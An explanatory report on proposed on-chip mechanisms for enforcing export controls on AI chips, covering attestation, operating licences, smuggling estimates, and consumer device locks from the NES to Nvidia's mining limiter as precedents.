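# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips, and the consumer device locks they resemble

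## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are and what they rest on

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, or in its firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages it), that verifies or limits where the chip operates, who uses it and for what. Some writers call this an "on-chip mechanism". AI chips are the data-centre processors on which companies train and run AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. A chip with such a mechanism might prove that it is in Malaysia rather than China, report how much computing it has done, or stop working when a permission expires.

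Much of the idea's appeal comes from devices that people already own. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that much of the technology on-chip governance would need was already in wide use. Apple's iPhone refuses applications that Apple has not authorised. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module, a small security device in a PC, to block cheats. CNAS added that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features. It repeated the examples that December in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

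These examples differ in whether the owner wants the control to work. Google is checking its own machines, so it does. On the iPhone and the gaming PC, the control can work against the person holding the device, and the same is true of an exported AI chip whose owner would like to move it. In its January 2024 report, CNAS claimed that the necessary functions exist, but wrote that commercial versions typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand and need hardening before anyone relies on them to enforce export controls.

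Not all the precedents are flattering. The December paper puts the security processor in Apple's products, which helps deter theft, in the same category as the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door through which officials could read private data.

### Why governments look to chips

A government could try to control advanced AI by regulating data, algorithms or finished models, but these are all easy to copy, unlike computing power, or compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sets out the usual argument for regulating compute. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips and the buyer cannot download them instead. It is also quantifiable, because engineers can measure the work of training in floating-point operations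 (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

Governing AI chips is easier because few firms make the best ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design, and ASML among the makers of manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at those chips would affect almost no one else who uses electronics.

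Neither advantage is secure. A count of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, and as chips and algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability takes less hardware. CNAS concludes that hardware controls must keep widening to achieve the same end. The industry may not stay concentrated either. Ansari cites an estimate that the harder mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. Ansari argues that the concentration may last about that long.

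### Where export controls lose sight of the chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the 2023 rule, which CNAS quotes, BIS also asked for proposals to exempt chips with "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models.

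Export policy has changed several times since then. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews applications to export certain chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to congressional committee figures reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them.

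Checks on exported chips remain weakest after the sale. Before shipment, an exporter screens its buyer, partly against the Entity List, an official list of barred organisations. After that, CNAS wrote, neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds the chips. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler formed a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China.

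US export law still applies to a chip after it is sold, and BIS extended that law further on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the movement of an exported chip to a place or user its licence does not allow). Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that sells significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the licence requirement covers later changes of use and binds whoever has the chips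 at that point, even if they took no part in the original sale.

But BIS still finds out who uses the chips by asking, and a dishonest data centre can give false answers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign to resolve before shipping.

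Site visits are better evidence than paperwork, but they fail too. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a case against associates of the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off genuine servers and put them on dummies for the auditors. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is more ambiguous. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, and that Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A reliable remote location check would have settled much of this, except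 that chips stored unpowered in a warehouse cannot respond to one.

### How many chips get through

The best-documented recent estimate of computing power smuggled into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's.

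Epoch estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for claims that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each one sells in a year, added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, and got about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export side.

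The inputs to Epoch's estimate are very uncertain. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggled compute is discovered, but its range is 10% to 80%. Its range for one vendor's sales in 2024 is 204 to 12,000 chips. Epoch acknowledges that averaging two skewed distributions narrows the spread and raises the median, so the combined interval is narrower than the evidence supports. The two estimates being averaged also rely on some of the same cases.

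Agreement with earlier estimates supports Epoch's estimate less than it seems to, because they are not fully independent. According to Epoch, CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's method for the Chinese side. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces, which it described as patchy and likely unreliable data.

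Other figures are much lower or much higher. C4ADS, a US nonprofit, traced only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in transaction records from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so its total is closer to a minimum than an estimate. At the high end, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells market data, and they give no uncertainty range.

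Their public evidence is customs data. China records far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records shipping to China, which shows that goods pass through third countries. Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code, so the evidence for what the goods are is their price. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, too much for ordinary machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes a similar gap for 2024–25, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

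Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires another guess, because SemiAnalysis has not said what the 1.5 gigawatts includes. If it counts only the rated power of the processors, it corresponds to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million of them, according to the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The number is lower if the figure also includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

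Nvidia rejects this account. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and was negligible. Court cases are a poor measure because most diversion never reaches court. The denominator also matters, since 3% of the world's compute is a small share for Nvidia but, on Epoch's median estimate, a third of what China has. The evidence reasonably supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but the median itself deserves little confidence.

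Smuggling is also only one way Chinese companies reach restricted chips. Grunewald points out that Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for large arrangements of this kind. A location check would not flag those servers, because they are in their declared location.

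### Locating, reporting and blocking

The problem a mechanism can address depends on its function. Location verification addresses smuggling by establishing that a chip is in, or near, the place where its licence allows it to be. Usage reporting gives a trustworthy account of what the chip has done, such as the number of operations in a training run. Regulators currently lack such an account. Ansari observes that the compute thresholds in EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Blocking stops or slows the chip when some condition is not met. Its best-known form is the operating licence, a signed permission that expires.

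Writers classify these mechanisms differently. Ansari sorts 20 proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement, while O'Gara and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from those that enforce rules. The distinction between reporting and blocking is the one that matters in practice, because a mistaken block shuts down a paying customer's data centre, while a false location report sends an investigator to the wrong building.

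Any of these functions can be built into software, firmware or the silicon itself. For example, a check that stops a chip when its permission expires could go in the driver, the software through which the server controls the chip. The maker could issue it right away for every chip in the field, but an owner with administrator rights could replace the driver. Firmware is harder to replace, because the chip can reject any version its maker hasn't approved. Firmware updates can still reach chips already sold, so CNAS proposed them as a first step for exports to risky destinations. A circuit in the silicon is the hardest to remove, but it requires a new generation of chips and can't be patched if the design is wrong.

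A function is also no stronger than the weakest layer it depends on. The H100 already has counters in its silicon for operations, memory traffic and power, but engineers built them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari judges them the weakest of the metering designs against a determined adversary.

### How a chip proves what it is running

A verifier in California, perhaps the chip's maker, might want to know what firmware an AI chip in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur is running. The server, the network and the building all belong to somebody who may have reason to lie.

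The basic tool is the digital signature. The maker holds a private key *sk*, a large secret number, and publishes a matching public key *pk*. The maker uses the private key to compute a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), for a message *m*. Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed that message, bit for bit. Makers sign their firmware this way, which is called code signing. They also use a hash function *H*, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same fingerprint.

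When the operator near Kuala Lumpur switches on the server, the chip first runs a small piece of code stored in permanent, read-only memory. The chip also holds the maker's public key and its own unique private key. At the factory, the maker signed a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. This code and these keys are the root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on them but nothing on the chip checks them.

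In secure boot, the read-only code loads the firmware and verifies the maker's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece of software in the same way. Otherwise, the chip halts. An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so designers can add a counter that only goes up and have the chip refuse any version below the current count.

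The chip also records each piece of code as it loads. It keeps a value *r*, which starts at zero, and before running a piece of code *c* it replaces *r* with *H*(*r*, *H*(*c*)). The final *r* depends on every piece and on their order. Software that loads later can add to the record, but it can't feasibly return *r* to a value that untampered code would have produced.

Remote attestation lets the verifier in California check the result from overseas. The verifier sends a new random number *n* for each exchange. The chip uses its private key to sign *n* and *r* together, then returns the signature, *r* and its certificate. The verifier confirms that the maker signed the certificate, that the chip's key made the signature, that *n* is the number just sent, and that *r* matches the approved firmware. Without the random number, the operator could record one good reply, load different firmware,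 and replay the recording at every later check.

The operator still controls the rest of the machine and might read or alter a program while it runs. A trusted execution environment guards against this by using hardware to keep the operating system and the administrator out of part of the processor. The signed reply includes a fingerprint of the program in that area. If the program counts the operations in a training run, the verifier can trust the total without seeing the data or the model. CNAS relies on this to argue that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring.

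A correct reply proves that something with access to the chip's private key signed the verifier's number after the verifier sent it. It does not prove that the firmware is sound, because approved code can contain flaws, and an attacker who exploits one after start-up can leave *r* unchanged. It also does not prove that the key is still inside the chip, since someone who extracts the key in a laboratory can produce perfect replies on a laptop. Much therefore depends on physical protection. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors afterwards that somebody has interfered. The maker must also guard its own signing key, because anyone who steals it can make any firmware look approved.

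The chip's reply does not show where the chip is. It would be the same from Kuala Lumpur as from Shenzhen, so designs for location verification also measure how long the reply takes to arrive. Nor does the reply identify who is using the chip or why, and approved firmware runs the same way for a local hospital as for a barred company renting the server from abroad. A verifier who receives no reply learns very little, because the chip may be broken, in storage, offline or in China. Under an operating licence, the chip stops working unless the licence is renewed, so the owner bears the consequences of a missing reply.

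## Application controls in phones, consoles and PCs, 1985 to 2026

Nintendo began selling its Entertainment System (NES) in North America in 1985, with a chip that blocked any game cartridge Nintendo had not approved. Its reasons were commercial. As Mailland recounts in *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, console makers at the end of the 1970s sold their machines at a loss and earned the money back on their own cartridges. In late 1979 four designers left Atari and helped found Activision, which sold games for Atari's console without Atari's permission. Atari sued but failed to stop it. Other publishers followed, the market filled with games, many of them poor, and in late 1983 it crashed. Nintendo, and later Sega, wanted a way to keep out unapproved games without having to win a lawsuit.

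In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, the appeals judge Rader (1992) explained that Nintendo's console contained a "lock" chip and each authorised cartridge contained a "key" chip, both running a secret program called 10NES. When a player inserted a cartridge, the key chip sent a coded message, and the console would not run the game unless it detected that message. The message did not depend on the game, so the lock could confirm that a cartridge contained a working key but could not distinguish an approved game from any other program in the same cartridge. Code signing can make that distinction because a signature is valid for only one exact file.

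Nintendo controlled the games by making the cartridges itself. A licensee gave Nintendo its game, Nintendo put it into cartridges with the key chip, and the licensee bought the cartridges to sell. Under the terms that Rader lists, a licensee could release five new NES games a year and could not license them for a rival console for two years. Nintendo defended its policy as a way to control the quality and quantity of games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*. The cap on new games addresses the glut of 1983, but the two-year ban has no obvious link to quality. Nintendo held an estimated 80% of a $5 billion US market at the time. Competitors filed antitrust suits, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated.

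Later consoles check the game itself. Microsoft's first Xbox, in 2001, verified a digital signature on each game, and its successors and rivals work in a similar way. By then console makers also wanted to stop game copying and online cheating. Internet connections let them send new firmware to repair a broken lock and block modified consoles from their online services.

### The iPhone's chain of signatures

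The iPhone extends signature checks from its first start-up code to every app. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) documents these checks and describes the silicon as the foundation for the rest of the device's security.

When someone turns on an iPhone, its main processor runs the Boot ROM, read-only code that Apple puts in the chip during fabrication. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the Boot ROM contains an Apple public key, which it uses to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Phones with an A9 or earlier processor have one more loading stage before iBoot. The cellular modem has its own signed start-up, and so does the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that limits access to the user's data. If one of the main checks fails, the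 owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

An AI chip's secure boot follows the same sequence. The device performs the check itself, so a phone can do it without a network connection.

Once the kernel is running, it controls which apps may run. All executable code must be signed with a certificate issued by Apple, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Apple confirms each developer's real-world identity before issuing the certificate, and reviews apps before they enter the App Store. Today's AI chips verify their firmware but have no equivalent check on AI programs, so they run whatever the owner loads.

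CNAS attributes the iPhone's control over apps to on-chip mechanisms, and in December 2024 it credited the Secure Enclave in particular. According to Apple, however, the Secure Enclave verifies its own software, the Boot ROM starts the chain that verifies the operating system, and the kernel, which is software, enforces the restrictions on apps. The hardware ensures that the kernel is Apple's but not that it is free of flaws, so control over apps also depends on a large body of software that Apple has to keep repairing.

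Installing an operating system requires a separate permission, which Apple grants to one phone at a time. The phone sends Apple's server a cryptographic hash of each component it is about to install, a random number and its chip's unique identifier. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the server compares the hashes with those of the versions it currently allows. If they match, it signs them together with the identifier and the random number. The phone verifies this approval when it starts. An owner cannot use an approval from another phone, because the identifier would not match, and the random number guards against the reuse of an old approval. When Apple stops signing a version with a known flaw, owners can no longer install it.

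This resembles an operating licence, since a remote server can refuse approval. But the approval covers only installation and does not expire, so a phone that its owner never updates will keep starting for years without contacting Apple. On an AI chip, the same design would stop an owner from going back to flawed firmware, but it would not stop a smuggled chip that already runs an approved version from working.

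### Permissions that expire

The iPhone's closest equivalent to an operating licence is the provisioning profile, a signed file that authorises an app to run. According to Apple's developer technical note *TN3125*, a profile specifies who may sign the code, which apps they may sign, where and when those apps may run, and which protected features they may use. It restricts where an app may run by listing device identifiers, not locations, and when by setting an expiry date, typically no more than a year away.

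Most iPhone users never encounter a profile's expiry date, because when a developer submits an app to the App Store, Apple checks the profile and then signs the app again without it. Expiry matters mainly for apps in testing and for in-house apps, which a company writes for its own staff and distributes outside the store.

An in-house app needs both a valid profile and a valid signing certificate. The profile lasts 12 months, after which the phone removes it and the app will not launch. The company's signing certificate lasts three years, or until the company's membership of Apple's enterprise programme ends, if that is sooner. When a user first opens the app, the phone checks with an Apple server that the certificate is still valid. The phone stores the result for three to seven days, and checks again only after that period has ended and someone has restarted the phone. If Apple has revoked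 the certificate by then, the app stops working.

These intervals are a compromise, and any operating licence would need the same one. If the phone relies on a successful check for a week, staff can keep using the apps through a network failure, but so can someone whose permission Apple has just withdrawn. A shorter interval would cut that person off sooner but leave staff less time to work through a failure. The stakes are lower on a phone, because a refusal disables one company's apps and not the whole device.

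In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook was meant to use only for its own employees. Facebook had used it to distribute an app that tracked how people used their phones and the web, and had paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install the app, according to Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). Apple called the distribution "a clear breach of their agreement". Facebook replied that participants had consented, and that fewer than 5% were teenagers, all with signed parental consent forms.

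The revocation also disabled iPhone apps unrelated to the research programme, which Facebook's employees used for email, office communication and ordering food from the cafeteria. Apple blocked Google's in-house apps the same week, after reports of a similar programme, and restored both companies' access within days (Meyer, 2019, *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*).

Apple's action against Facebook is the nearest consumer precedent for enforcing a limit on end use. Facebook obtained its certificate legitimately but used it for a purpose the agreement did not allow, much as a licensed data centre might rent chips to a barred customer. The certificate system let Apple penalise Facebook quickly and effectively, but it did not uncover the breach, and Apple acted only after TechCrunch reported on the app.

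Expiry can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In February 2017 several Mac apps, including Soulver and PDFpen, crashed on launch because their developers' certificates had expired, according to MacRumors' *Expiring Developer Certificates Causing Some Mac Apps to Refuse to Launch* (2017). An expired provisioning profile also disabled the password manager 1Password. The company explained that the Mac still allowed its main program to run but blocked a small helper program it needed. Apple now gives the profiles of Mac apps sold outside its store an expiry date far in the future. A data-centre operator could lose an expensive training run to a similar lapse.

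### Google's servers and multiplayer games

Google's verification of its own servers resembles the remote attestation that designers propose for AI chips more closely than the iPhone's controls do. In September 2024, Google described its adversaries as technicians or contractors with physical access, staff who misuse their system access, and outsiders who break in over the network.

Each machine on Google's production network needs a credential, a private key with a certificate, to exchange data with other machines. Google stores the credential encrypted on the machine, and a security chip called Titan lets the machine decrypt it only if the machine started with approved firmware and an approved operating system. If Google discovers a flaw in a kernel, it distributes a corrected version, issues new credentials that only the corrected version can decrypt, and revokes the old ones. Any machine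 still running the flawed kernel then can't exchange data with the others until it updates.

Google also checks a machine just before giving it work. The service that assigns jobs remotely attests the machine and compares the result with a signed policy that lists its expected hardware and software. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that the policy is stored on the machine itself and that the verifier keeps its own copy of the list of revoked policies. This lets the verifier finish the check even when other Google services are down. Designers of an AI chip licence would face a similar problem, because a licence server failure could stop every chip that depends on it.

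A machine that fails the check receives no customer jobs, and Google's repair system automatically tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from bugs in Google's own software releases, though some might be attacks. A release stops automatically if failures start to rise. Failures disrupt Google little, because other machines take over the work. The owner of an AI chip abroad would have more reason to worry about false alarms, particularly if somebody else controlled the check and the repair.

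Google's refusal is effective because the machine depends on Google for its jobs, its data and its connections to other machines. A stolen server that failed the check would be useless inside Google's network, but the check itself would not stop it from running other software elsewhere. Similarly, a smuggled AI chip gets its data and programs from its new owner, so a failed attestation has no effect on the chip unless it is also designed to stop working in response.

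Google's data centres also have metal detectors that can spot someone carrying out storage drives, and a dishonest technician has to work among colleagues. Even so, Google acknowledged in May 2024 that an attacker might physically intercept the connection between the main processor and the security chip to obtain a machine's credential, and said it was developing a standard defence. The owner of a smuggled chip could attempt such an attack in private and without a time limit.

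Publishers of PC games check players on the players' own computers, using an anti-cheat program on the PC and the publisher's servers. The PC's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can attest to the software that started the machine. The checks target players who want to cheat, often with software bought from specialist sellers. Since 2021, Riot Games has required people who play its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 to have a TPM and secure boot switched on.

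A player whose PC fails the requirement cannot join a match, though the PC still runs everything else. The player may need to change a setting or get a newer computer. Like Google's check, the requirement works because the company imposing it controls something the user wants, in this case access to the publisher's servers. It would be much harder to enforce on a game that people play alone and offline.

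CNAS's claim that games use the TPM to prevent cheating is too strong, because a sound record of how the PC started does not show what the player ran afterwards. Requiring only that a TPM be present is also a weaker test than having a remote server check a signed record from it, though the two could look like the same requirement to the player. Publishers can tolerate these weaknesses because a cheat who gets through spoils some matches and may lose the account later. With AI chips, one missed shipment could give a barred buyer thousands of them.

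Attestation can also serve the customer instead of the owner of the machine. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM specification, argues that cloud customers now expect continuous proof that the machines handling their sensitive work are genuine and behave correctly. If a machine fails attestation, the customer can withhold its data. This gives cloud companies a commercial reason to cooperate that smugglers do not have.

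### How long the locks held

Several of the best-known consumer locks failed while the product was still on sale. The dates below are for the first widely known failure.

| Lock | Product first sold | Lock failed | Could the maker repair it by update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo NES | 1985 (North America) | 1989 | No |
| Sega Genesis | 1988 (Japan); Sega added the lock to later units | 1991 | No |
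| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Partly |
| iPhone software restrictions | June 2007 | July 2007 | Usually |
| iPhone Boot ROM, models 4S to X | October 2011 | September 2019 | No |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | No; Nintendo changed the hardware in later units |

The NES lock resisted Atari Games, a successor to part of the original Atari, for some time. The company began trying to reproduce the lock in 1986 and failed, took a licence from Nintendo in December 1987, and only later sold cartridges that worked without Nintendo's chip. Mailland dates the failure of Nintendo's lock to 1989 and of Sega's to 1991, when another publisher, Accolade, got past it. The consoles had no way to receive updates, so neither maker could fix the lock on consoles already sold.

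Nintendo's business survived the failure of its lock. Courts stopped Atari Games from selling its cartridges, and Nintendo still dominated the US market in 1991. The lock only had to keep most publishers inside the licensing system, because Nintendo could sue the rest. An export control on AI chips has less room for failure, because the buyers it is meant to stop may be beyond the reach of US courts.

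Whether a maker can repair a lock depends largely on where the flaw is. Apple has repeatedly fixed flaws in the iPhone's operating system with updates, though researchers have kept finding new ones. It could not fix the Boot ROM flaw of 2019 this way, because nobody can rewrite that code after manufacture. Making a root of trust permanent prevents owners from altering it, but also prevents the maker from correcting it. Even when an update can fix a flaw, it must be installed, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has good reason not to install it.

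The table overstates how secure some of these products were, because it dates each failure from when the flaw became public, and somebody may have been using the flaw earlier. The Boot ROM flaw existed for almost eight years before anyone published it. Hobbyists usually announce their successes, but a company running smuggled AI chips would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Some locks have lasted much longer. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and its start-up security had no widely known break for more than ten years. Microsoft also let hobbyists run their own software in a separate developer mode, which removed one common motive for attacking the console. So not every lock fails quickly, but several large companies shipped flaws they could not fix, even with their own revenue at stake.

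### Removing apps at a government's request

In most countries, iPhone users have no ordinary way to install an app once Apple removes it from the App Store, so a government that wants to keep an app off iPhones can put pressure on a single company. Android phones are usually more open, and Facebook's research app stayed available on them after Apple intervened.

In July 2017 Apple removed many virtual private network (VPN) apps from its Chinese store. These apps encrypt a user's internet traffic and can give access to sites that the Chinese government blocks. Apple said that new regulations required VPN providers to have a government licence and that the apps did not comply. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that Apple would rather not have removed them but followed the law wherever it did business. Apple later told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps in China that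 year. ExpressVPN, whose app was removed, accused Apple of helping Chinese censorship.

On 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app in which allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates. Russian officials had already declared his organisation extremist and threatened the companies with penalties. Apple told the developers that the app contained content illegal in Russia. Navalny's allies called the removal political censorship.

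The US government has also made such requests. On 2 October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app in which people reported sightings of immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared the app to navigation services that let drivers report police speed traps. That December he sued officials, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech.

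Apple's legal justification for removing apps is strongest in China, where it could point to a licensing rule and would have risked its business by refusing. It is weaker for ICEBlock, which Apple removed after an official demand without a court order. Critics object more generally that officials can demand removals only because Apple has kept the power to carry them out. Apple replies that central control also protects users from malicious apps. Its documentation supports part of that claim, since identity checks on developers make it harder to distribute malware anonymously. Both arguments can be correct, because the same mechanism lets Apple block malware and censor apps.

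In these cases the governments had Apple remove apps from its store, which prevents new downloads and updates but generally leaves installed copies working. Apple's stronger power is to revoke a certificate, which can disable copies already in use, as it did at Facebook. An operating licence for AI chips would let its issuer disable the whole chip, and any government with authority over the issuer could try to direct how it used that power.

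## Limits and remote locks on products already sold, 2010 to 2023

In 2010 Intel began selling a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6950, with some of its circuitry switched off. For more speed, buyers could purchase a code that unlocked extra cache (fast memory inside the processor) and Hyper-Threading, which lets one core work on two tasks at once. The scheme covered only this model. According to TechRadar, the press and enthusiasts were hostile, and Intel soon dropped the scheme.

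Intel tried again with data-centre processors. According to TechSpot, it unveiled Software Defined Silicon in 2021 and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, which went on sale in January 2023, contained accelerators (circuits for particular jobs) that customers could pay to activate, as did the fifth generation. Customers could either buy a one-time activation, during manufacturing or after purchase, or pay for metered use.

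The seller of such a licence has to tie it to one processor, or a customer could buy one licence and copy it to a thousand servers. The seller usually does this by signing a file that lists the feature and the processor's unique identifier, which any other processor will reject. Apple uses the same method to approve an operating system for a single iPhone. O'Gara and colleagues describe signed licences for AI chips that would work in much the same way.

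CNAS wrote in January 2024 that some businesses already used hardware operating licences. On Demand shows that a major chipmaker was willing to sell server processors with some features available only under licence. But unlike the operating licences proposed for AI chips, a one-time activation needs no renewal, and a customer who never buys an activation still has a working processor.

Intel appears to have ended On Demand. It archived the public code repository in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* took this as a sign that active development had ended. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, and guesses that its unpopularity is the reason. TechRadar's explanation is that buyers expect a chip they have paid for to do everything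 it physically can. This is better evidence of what customers want than of how secure the lock was, because few people had much reason to attack it when a company that wanted an accelerator could buy the licence or a rival's processor.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nvidia's customers had a stronger motive. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because other people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. A mining computer makes a huge number of guesses at the answer to a puzzle and earns coins when it guesses right. Its hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

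*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February 2021 that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* explained that the limit applied only to Ethereum's algorithm and closely related ones, so miners of some other currencies could still mine at full speed. Nvidia also launched a line of processors for professional miners that could not display graphics, so it could still sell to the customers it was turning away from the RTX 3060.

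Nvidia applied the limit only to the new model, not to cards people already owned, and announced this a week before the new card went on sale, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Buyers could know what they were getting, which makes the limit easier to defend than one added later by an update.

Nvidia claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the mining limit, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware protected the limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. Early reports that Chinese miners had beaten the limit were wrong. None of the Chinese miners and pool operators interviewed for The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* had seen a working bypass.

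Nvidia then removed the limit by accident. In March 2021 it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked the complete limiting code, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits it accidentally unlocked the RTX 3060 for crypto miners* (2021) dates Nvidia's confirmation to 16 March, about three weeks after the card's launch. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners could keep their copies. Checking the driver's origin would not have helped, because it came from Nvidia.

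In May a new driver restored the limit on the RTX 3060. Nvidia also extended it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which began shipping late that month. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said the boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate". The new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, so an owner could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver.

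The new version was fully effective for about three months. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced that its program could reach 70% of the cards' unrestricted speed. On 7 May 2022 it announced that the program could reach 100% on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported that others had verified the result. Within weeks the program reached about 90% on those two models, according to Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*.

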